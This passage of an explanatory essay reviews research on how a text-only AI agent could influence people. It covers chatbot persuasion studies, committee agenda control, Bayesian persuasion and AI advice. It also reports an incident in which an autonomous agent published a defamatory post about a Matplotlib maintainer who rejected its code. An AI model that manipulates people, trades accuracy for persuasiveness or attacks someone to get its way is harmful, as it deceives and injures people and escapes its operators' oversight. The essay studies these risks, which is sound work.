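Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,300 Americans. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbot had more effect on people who had opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed. In Massachusetts, it moved opinion on legalizing psychedelic drugs by ten points or more, perhaps because fewer people had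 settled views on the subject. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, set out to discover what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 19 language models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. These are the gains from the changes they tried:

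| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

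The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the models to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw people out sympathetically, worked worse than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the person helped least, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its words to each reader's psychology.

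Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring. They found no clear gain from interaction either, but in the British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

A later contest with human experts also suggests that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute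 and a half to write.

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the AI had to keep its messages as short as the debaters' and write at their pace, which cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. In these experiments, the AI had no advantage over the best humans when it had to be brief, whereas the idea of steering with small messages rests partly on a very capable agent being able to find exactly the right few words.

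### The cost in accuracy

The British experiments also showed that making the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average chatbot they tested.

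Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the contest with the debaters, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false. Checking each claim would not remove the problem, because accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as David Rand, who worked on both Lin's experiments and the British ones, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

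### From opinions to actions

People who agree with a cause may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. In the larger of two experiments, people who had talked with a chatbot about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked with one about a neutral topic.

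The methods that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, and mainly got signatures from people who already did. An agent can therefore prompt action without changing anyone's mind, but only where enough people already support the cause. Signing a petition is also far easier than joining a strike or abandoning a party one has always voted for.

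### How quickly persuasion fades

In Lin's experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. In the British experiments of 2025, 36 to 42 percent remained. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The fading must slow down over time, because an effect that lost 60 percent of its size every month would shrink to about one ten-thousandth after ten months, but about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Most people apparently drift back to their old opinion within weeks, while a few keep some of their new opinion for much longer. The effect on actions may not last even that long. The AI systems also raised much more money for the charity Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but the researchers found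 no effect from either when they offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

Repeated conversations might keep an opinion in place, but nobody has measured this for AI, and it is difficult to measure even for ordinary news. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, but that testing whether the effects of several add up would take an unrealistic number of participants.

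### Reaching people outside paid experiments

All these participants were paid to take part, and few voters would choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a political chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how hard it is to find people who will talk to one. They advertised on Meta's social networks, offering a dollar to anyone who would talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 people, or one in 2,300 of those who saw it.

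Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video adverts. The comparison is generous to the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot would work as well on the public as on paid participants, while the adverts would keep only 1 percent of their effect. The experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14 percent for the adverts. At that rate, the adverts would cost about $7 per person, much less than the chatbot.

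Chatbots have become more persuasive since then. The ones Chen and colleagues tested were about as persuasive as real campaign adverts, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models were more persuasive than such adverts. Reaching a large audience may still matter more than being persuasive. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

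An assistant that people already use has less trouble finding an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics (Hackenburg et al., 2026). If one of these chatbots slightly favoured a party in every such conversation, it could reach more voters than any campaign, and reach them repeatedly. But anyone could ask it the same questions and notice the bias, and rival parties and chatbots would argue the other way.

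### Three articles and the national conversation

News articles can reach people who would never talk politics with a chatbot. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes 35 experiments with 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on one subject within a broad area such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly picked one of them for publishing the articles.

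On the first day, Twitter posts about the broad subject area rose by 19 percent. Over the week there were 13,166 extra posts, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's total. The effect had gone by the sixth day. Since each experiment added about three articles, each article led to well over 4,000 extra posts on average. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' view.

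That could have happened without people changing their minds, because the articles may have prompted those who already agreed to speak up. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with a large German news site to compare how true and false news affected readers. The news greatly changed readers' factual beliefs but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

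A few articles can therefore make a country talk about a chosen subject for several days. The American researchers usually picked quiet weeks, so the effect might be different in busy news weeks. As with false headlines, a text-only agent would need somebody willing to publish what it wrote.

### Assassinations that succeed or fail

Chance can change a country's institutions as well as what its people talk about. In November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. He had gone early to catch a train because fog had grounded his plane. Nobody can say what would have happened to Germany if the weather had been clear, but with enough assassination attempts, researchers can compare countries where the leader died with countries where the leader survived.

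*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Jones and Olken argue that once an attempt is under way, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt, and on average the change lasted. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. The deaths of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions, presumably because democracies have rules for replacing their leaders and depend less on any one of them.

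This is unusually good evidence that small accidents can have large political effects, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use them to steer politics. An increase of 13 percentage points suggests that most such deaths brought no move towards democracy. Part of the gap may also come from failed attempts making democracy less likely, because autocrats who survived used them as a reason to tighten their control.

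### The opening of the Berlin Wall

On 9 November 1989 East Germany's leaders approved new rules under which citizens could apply for permission to travel to the West. The rules were to take effect the next morning. Günter Schabowski, the ruling party's spokesman, had missed the discussion. He read the rules out near the end of a televised press conference that evening, and a journalist asked when they would take effect. Schabowski looked through his papers and said that, as far as he knew, they took effect immediately.

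News agencies and West German television, which many East Germans watched, reported that the border was open. Thousands of people went to the crossings in Berlin, where the guards knew nothing about it. Late that night Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, could get no clear orders from his superiors and opened the gate himself. Schabowski's answer was wrong when he gave it, but it came true within hours because people acted on it.

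Schabowski's few words had such a large effect because he was a senior official speaking on television, so everyone who went to the border could expect others to be there. The same claim from a stranger would probably have sent nobody. The officials who had written the rules he read out were in roughly the position of a text-only agent. They had wanted people to queue for permits in an orderly way, but by midnight they had lost control of the border.

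### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran explained why revolutions like this surprise nearly everyone. People under a repressive government often hide what they think, which he calls preference falsification. The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan in his shop window because he could get into trouble if he didn't. Passers-by cannot tell whether he believes it, and every such window makes the government look more popular than it is.

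Each person also has a threshold for joining open opposition, as in Granovetter's riot. A country days away from a revolution may therefore look the same as one that will stay quiet for decades. The first protesters can't foresee how many others will follow them, because they don't know their neighbours' opinions.

A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Professional revolutionaries can also fail to foresee revolutions. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the tsar fell within two months.

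Kuran also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the old government has gone, its former supporters have good reason to say they had always opposed it, so historians find plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could see at the time.

His account is hard to test in advance, since any quiet country might be hiding opposition. If it is right, a controller who wanted to start a revolution could not observe how much opposition people were hiding. An AI that talks privately with millions of people might learn some of what they hide from their neighbours, but people afraid of the police would have reason to lie to it because it might keep a record.

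### Triggers and deep causes

Many historians doubt that Schabowski's mistake mattered much. By November 1989 Hungary had opened its border with Austria, hundreds of thousands of East Germans were demonstrating, and the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to keep its allies' governments in power. The new rules would have let many people travel soon anyway. In this view deep causes determine what happens, and if one trigger doesn't appear, another will. Lorenz took a similar view of butterflies and tornadoes.

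Historians who emphasize contingency, the dependence of events on accidents, answer that when and how an event happens can change its result. The Chinese government had shot protesters in Beijing five months earlier, and a nervous guard in Berlin could have fired into the crowd. If the border had opened gradually, the party might have kept some control over what followed.

The disagreement depends partly on how often suitable triggers occur compared with how long the underlying conditions last. Suppose a government will stay fragile for two more years, and events that could bring it down happen at random, once every three months on average. If one of them fails to happen, the chance that no other follows in those two years is about 1 in 3,000. If such events happen once every five years on average, that chance is 67 percent, and a single accident may decide whether the government survives.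 East Germany in late 1989 was probably much closer to the first case, with new crises every week, so Schabowski more likely determined the night the Wall opened than whether it opened.

Voting ends on a fixed day, so if one chance event doesn't happen, there is no time for another to take its place. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and with it the presidency. In one county, a Democratic official had printed the candidates' names on two facing pages so that older voters could have larger type. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in 2001 that this layout led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore, the Democratic nominee, to vote for another candidate by mistake. Deep causes had divided the state almost evenly, and the page layout was enough to decide the result.

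Of the two routes, only persuasion lets someone choose the direction of the effect in advance. A campaign can test a message on a few thousand people, see which way it moves them, and then use it on millions. In a close election, even a small and temporary effect may be enough, although both sides usually know where the close contests are and concentrate their efforts there. In a single event, a small remark can have a large effect, but the right remark is hard to choose on purpose. Someone in East Berlin would have had to know how many people were ready to go to the border and what an officer without orders would do when they arrived, which even the secret police, with a vast network of informers, did not know.

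## Agendas, advice and decisions inside organizations

A committee's decision is much easier to predict than a crowd's behavior because members usually argue about what they want before they vote, and written rules turn their votes into a decision. Someone who knows the members' preferences and the rules can sometimes pick the outcome just by choosing the order of the votes. An AI that only writes text could do this if someone asked it to draft the agenda.

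### The order of votes

Suppose Priya, Tom and Ruth must choose one of four plans. Priya ranks them a, b, c, d; Tom ranks them b, c, d, a; and Ruth ranks them c, d, a, b. The chair holds a vote between two plans, then between the winner and another plan, and so on until one is left.

The chair first calls a vote between c and b. Priya and Tom prefer b, so b wins. Priya and Ruth then choose a over b, and in the last vote Tom and Ruth choose d over a. The committee adopts d, although all three members prefer c. Nobody cheats, and in each vote every member chooses the plan they prefer.

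The chair could have made any of the four plans win:

| Order of votes | Winner if members vote for the plan they prefer | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| c against b, then a, then d | d | b |
| d against c, then b, then a | a | c |
| a against c, then d, then b | b | a |
| a against b, then c, then d | c | b |

The last column assumes that everyone knows the agenda and everyone else's preferences. Under the first agenda, Priya can then see that her favourite, a, would lose to d in the final vote, so she votes for b instead, because b can beat d. Far-sighted voters never end up with d, which they all like less than c, but the chair can still choose among the other three plans.

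The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority voting on several issues at once is generally open to this kind of control. Liu explains in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* that unless some policy can beat every other, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to almost any pattern of preferences. The chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than another available one.

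In three majority votes, a committee can go from a nearly equal split of money to giving one member almost all of it. Three members start by splitting $100 into shares of $33, $33 and $34, and each votes for whatever gives them more. The third member proposes $0, $40 and $60, which passes with the second member's support. The next proposal, $10, $0 and $90, passes with the first member's support. The second member, who now has nothing, then votes for $0, $1 and $99, which also passes.

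A chair usually can't change the outcome by reordering the votes when members disagree about only one issue. If that issue is how much to spend, and each member prefers amounts closer to their own favourite, the middle member's favourite beats every other amount in a majority vote, so it wins in any order.

A chair who sets the agenda and knows how members rank the options can steer a committee deliberately, working out the whole sequence of votes before the meeting. Small errors don't grow from one vote to the next as they do from one bounce to the next in pinball. But the chair needs accurate rankings, because one member who votes unexpectedly can lead the committee through a different sequence of votes.

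In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Michael Levine and Charles Plott describe trying to influence a decision in their own flying club through the meeting agenda. The club had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Levine and Plott helped write the agenda, and the club chose the kind of fleet the two men wanted.

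One success could have been luck, so they also tested agendas on committees in the laboratory. They predicted the votes by assuming that people follow rules of thumb, such as voting for the group of options that contains their favourite. They concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but did not know how wide a range of circumstances this covered.

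### Limits on the agenda-setter

*Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, shows that it is much easier to lead a committee towards the centre of its members' opinions than away from it. Suppose three voters' favourite policies form a triangle with sides 10 units long, and everyone prefers policies closer to their own favourite. A single vote can move the outcome at most about 5.8 units away from the centre, which is the width of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Moving it 100 units out would take at least 18 votes, and members would probably notice where they were going long before then.

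Rules can also remove the chair's freedom. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Kenneth Shepsle replied to McKelvey by considering committees that vote on one issue at a time. If members' views on roads don't depend on what the committee spends on schools, the middle opinion wins on each issue and the order of the votes no longer affects the result. But someone has to decide what counts as a separate issue, so part of the power moves to whoever writes the rules.

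Political scientists disagree about how often voting cycles occur in real legislatures. William Riker argued that these cycles make the results of majority rule arbitrary and open to manipulation. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and rejected nearly all of them. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds no solid evidence that discussion before a vote prevents cycles. The dispute is hard to settle because a legislature votes on only a few of the possible pairs of options. If the committee in the example never votes on c against d, the record won't show that it adopted a plan nobody preferred to c.

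An outcome reached in this way lasts only while nobody can reopen the matter. If Ruth could propose c at the next meeting, everyone would vote for it over d. The club's decision was less likely to be reversed because the members had agreed to settle it in one evening, and aircraft are expensive to exchange.

### Choosing which evidence to produce

An adviser who has no say over the agenda may still influence what the decision-maker learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she would acquit everybody.

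An investigation that always found the truth would lead her to convict 30 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor can do better by choosing tests that never clear a guilty person but wrongly implicate three innocent people in seven:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict all 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit all 40 |

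The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. She still convicts when the result points to guilt, because the chance that the defendant is guilty is then 50 percent, which just meets her standard. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the investigation benefits only the prosecutor.

The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief, since a rational judge's beliefs over many cases must average out at the true 30 percent. He can only divide the cases so that as many as possible just reach her standard. The largest share of defendants he can get her to convict is therefore

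(share who are guilty) / (probability of guilt the judge requires)

or 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent. If she required 90 percent certainty, he could get only 33 percent, barely more than the truth would give him. He would also gain nothing if, instead of choosing between two verdicts, she set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, because the average fine would stay the same. This kind of persuasion works best on yes-or-no decisions with a low standard of proof.

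It also depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor must report the result honestly, whatever it is. If he could secretly change "innocent" to "guilty", he always would. The judge would know this, ignore his reports and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and that medical researchers must register trials before enrolling patients if they want to publish in major journals. These rules stop the sender from hiding or changing a result, but leave some freedom over which tests to run.

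The result is useful even when an adviser can't commit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that such an adviser can never gain more than one who can. As long as the judge reasons correctly and the facts of the example hold, no argument could get her to convict more than 60 defendants in 100 on average. The same limit would apply to an AI adviser with rational readers.

In the forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist connects the model with worries about persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion is that nobody can list all the possible states of the world in most real decisions. An AI that helps design a company's product tests or choose which figures go into a report would be in a position like the prosecutor's. It might come close to commitment if its users could check thousands of its past reports against what happened, but they could then also discover that half its warnings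 were false.

### Advice with nothing to back it

Most advice is what economists call cheap talk. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such advice can convey when the adviser and the listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose a department needs between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and only its head knows the true figure. The director wants to grant exactly what the department needs, but the head wants $10,000 more. If the director believed any exact figure the head reported, the head would add $10,000 to the true one, so the director can't take exact figures literally.

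The head can credibly say only whether the need is below or above $30,000. The director then grants the midpoint of the reported range, either $15,000 or $65,000. A head who needs exactly $30,000 would like $40,000, which is $25,000 from either grant. A head who needs less prefers the smaller grant and one who needs more prefers the larger, so neither gains by lying.

If the head wanted only $1,000 too much, the messages could distinguish seven ranges, but at $25,000 or more too much they could convey nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that people with the same interests can tell each other everything, while talk between people with completely opposed interests is worthless.

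Readers can protect themselves from an AI adviser whose aims differ from theirs by treating its advice as vague, but only if they know that the aims differ, which cheap-talk theory assumes. In laboratory experiments, people also tend to believe cheap talk more than the theory predicts.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Fréchette and Perego, 2019) tested both theories in one experiment. A sender chose a public rule for what to report, then learned the facts and could secretly revise the rule. The experimenters varied how likely the original rule was to stand. When senders could lie, a firmer commitment made their messages more informative, because receivers could rely on them. When senders could only hide facts, a firmer commitment made their messages less informative, because without commitment silence looks suspicious and senders have to reveal more.

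People therefore responded to commitment broadly as the theory predicts, but some senders behaved as if they had none. A capable AI might make this mistake less often, which would bring it closer to the ceiling but not above it.

### How far people follow AI advice

Experiments on AI advice show how much real people depart from the rational judge. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified job candidates for 16 occupations. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of one race. *BiasLab* (2026) reports their finding that people without AI help chose candidates from each group at equal rates, while those advised by the biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

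The 90 percent figure comes from the conditions where people followed the AI most. The participants also had little reason to resist its advice, since the candidates were equally good and nobody would have to work with the person chosen. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that advice can decide between similarly good candidates than that it can get a bad one hired.

Language models have consistent preferences that could tip such ties. Xu and Li (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models asked to screen applicants preferred résumés they had written themselves to equally good ones by people or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. An applicant who knows which model the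 employer uses can take advantage of this preference, even though no one chose it.

*BiasLab* tested models on statements about hiring and found that they uniformly favoured using AI to help with it. It warns organizations not to rely on a model's own opinion when deciding whether to adopt one. Its tests measured how models respond to statements, not what happens in actual hiring.

Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. The experimenters planted errors in the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. The doctors given bad advice evidently rejected some of it, since otherwise their scores would probably have fallen much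 further.

A judge in Wisconsin was harder to influence. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial that randomized whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on requiring cash bail. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70 percent of the time when it was hidden and about 75 percent when it was shown. The algorithm was a simple scoring system that could not produce arguments for its recommendations, so a language model might have had more influence.

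José Parra-Moyano and colleagues (2025) asked more than 300 executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with one another, and others consulted ChatGPT, before forecasting again. Those who talked to one another became more cautious on average, while those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse predictions.

Small shifts add up over many decisions, as they do over many readers. An adviser that changes the chance of a particular choice by five percentage points could change about 500 of 10,000 similar decisions. None of these experiments tested an AI pursuing its own goal over many decisions, or how long people would keep trusting it once they began to notice its mistakes.

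### AI-written letters to legislators

An author can also influence officials by posing as members of the public they answer to. In 2017 the American communications regulator asked for comments on its rules for internet providers and received 21.7 million. An organized campaign against the existing rules sent more than eight million, and one college student used a script to send seven million in support of them. Only 6 percent of all the comments were unique, which made the fraud easy to spot.

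Language models can make every letter different. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023), a Brookings article by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, describes their test of whether officials would notice that a model had written the letters. In 2020 they had students write letters for and against various policies and used these to train GPT-3. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and others by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often the legislators replied to each kind.

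The reply rate for the model's letters was only about two percentage points lower. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, and the model's was slightly higher on education, though that could have been chance. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights, the model's rate was about four points lower. Some of its letters contained signs that a machine had written them. One legislator became suspicious of a letter from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

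Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the gap would probably be smaller today. But a reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering, and answering politely is much easier than changing a position. Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote.

Kreps and Maurice Jakesch later studied legislators' replies to constituents. According to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, AI can increase people's trust in their legislators by making these replies more personal and responsive. If both sides use AI, one AI may write to an office where another drafts the answer, and many letters could then be exchanged with very little human attention.

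Officials have paid attention to letters partly because the effort of writing one shows that somebody cares about the subject. A letter that takes no effort to produce doesn't show this. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and public meetings as false letters become common. That would protect them from mass letters by invented constituents, but it would also reduce the influence of people who write their own.

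### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code change. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents with little supervision. Using an account named MJ Rathbun, it had proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners.

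The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh, according to Willison (2026). The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and of keeping AI agents out regardless of the quality of their code. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Most of these came from places that had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account or the original discussion. His estimate is informal, and people who commented may not be representative of everyone who read about the dispute.

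The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the incident with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the story and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized. A single blog post had led to a second set of falsehoods in a respected publication, but nobody had planned that, and it didn't help get the code accepted.

It was unclear at first whether the agent had acted on its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was sceptical of claims about autonomous agents in general, because people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Activity records showed that this agent had published its attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was running by itself at the time.

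The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator denies ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down, but included none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Shambaugh believes the operator's account, though outsiders can't fully check it. The operator apologized, but had let the agent run for six more days after the attack.

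Shambaugh recognized the author as an AI, understood how such agents worked, and had time to publish a detailed reply the same day. He thinks this protected his reputation and that most people would have been less prepared. The decision belonged to a few maintainers, not to the commenters. After looking at the proposal again, the maintainers concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular computer to be worth having. They would not have accepted the code from anyone. The agent's GitHub account is no longer active.

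## How much control an agent has when it can only write

Steering with small pushes requires a model of how the system responds, frequent observation, repeated access, pushes stronger than the noise, and no effective opponent. An agent that only writes may meet very few of these conditions or nearly all of them, depending on how many people it writes to, how often, and how much it learns about what they do next.

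### A single answer

Suppose an engineer asks an AI one question, reads its short answer and switches it off. The AI may have learned a lot about people from its training data, and perhaps nobody is working against it. But like a pinball player who launches the ball and walks away, it can't see what the engineer does with the answer or send a second message.

A short answer limits the AI less than one might expect. A yes or no lets it choose between only two futures, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences. Even if almost all of these are nonsense, the AI has more answers available than it could ever use. However, it has no way to predict which answer will lead to its goal twenty steps later.

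An AI that can only write can still determine an outcome that is one or two steps removed from its text. If a treasurer asks which of two equally good suppliers to use, the AI probably makes the choice by naming one. It would have similar influence if it drafted the agenda for a committee whose preferences it knew.

The answer can also be a plan with instructions for different cases, such as whom to approach next if the first person refuses. The reader then observes what happens and follows the instructions that fit, including for events the plan's author never sees. This only works if the reader follows the plan to the end, and anyone who reads it can ask what it is for.

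### A conversation

During a conversation, an AI can read each reply and adjust its next message, often with nobody arguing the other side. Afterwards the reader talks to other people and reads other things, and most of the change in opinion fades within a month. A conversation therefore works much better for influencing decisions the reader makes on the spot, such as signing a petition, than decisions months away.

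Some assistants now stay in contact much longer. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are always on and act without being prompted. They watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites, sign in to accounts with the user's permission, and make payments if the user confirms each one. Such an agent can see whether its advice was followed and try again the next day. It is also harder to call text-only, because programs turn its words into logins and purchases almost immediately.

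### One model and a billion readers

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. At that scale, a slight lean in its answers has a large total effect. If one user in a hundred asks for help choosing between two similar products in a given week, and the lean changes the choice of one in a hundred of those users, it changes 120,000 purchases that week.

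Copies of a model can push in the same direction without communicating or planning, because they share the same biases. For example, language models preferred résumés they had written themselves. A shared bias influences people without steering them, because each copy usually has no access to the results of other conversations. The company that runs the model can see those results in its records and adjust the bias through training.

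A lean this widespread also meets opposition from rival assistants. Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which cautions that monthly and weekly figures are not comparable. These rivals can offset one model's lean only if they don't share it.

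### The mechanisms compared

The table sets out how well each way of influencing people meets the needs of an agent that wants to steer them.

| Mechanism | Amplification | Is the direction known beforehand? | How long the effect lasts | Need for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Large if people can't judge for themselves, otherwise modest | Usually, though false downvotes had no net effect on one site | Fades while people keep choosing, but stays if they stop early | Little for one push, constant to keep a worse option ahead |
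| Tipping points | Anything from nothing to the whole group | Yes, but not whether anything will happen | Long, once nearly everyone has switched | High for a single well-placed start, lower for a large committed minority |
| Prices | At first, often tens of dollars of company value per dollar traded | Yes, on average | Fades partly or wholly, though it can last months in small prediction markets | Constant, to hold the price |
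| Rumours and runs | Very large when people are already nervous | Yes, but not whether anything will happen | Minutes to days for shares, permanent for a bank that closes | Little once a run starts, but choosing the moment takes close watching |
| Persuasion | Small for each reader, but it adds up | Yes, after testing | About a third to two fifths is left after a month | Repeated contact to maintain it |
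| Agendas | A few lines can settle a binding decision | Yes, if the author knows the members' preferences | Until someone can reopen the matter | Little |
| Advice | Large between equally good options, otherwise modest | Usually | As long as the decision stands | Little for one decision, more to keep the reader's trust |

The largest effects come from tipping points and runs, but nobody can tell beforehand whether a particular message will trigger one. Persuasion and advice are more dependable, but their effects are small unless the agent reaches many people or the reader hardly cares which option to choose. Writing an agenda comes closest to full control, but someone has to give the agent that job. An agent limited to a single answer would do best with an agenda or advice. An assistant with a billion users can rely on persuasion and has little need to look for tipping points.

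### Learning what works

An agent can find out which words work by trying them, but only if the same kind of event happens many times. Suppose half the people who ask an assistant about a subscription go on to buy it, and a new wording might raise this to 51 percent. The agent uses the old wording with one group and the new wording with another. If each group has n people, chance alone typically makes the groups differ by

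√(0.5/n)

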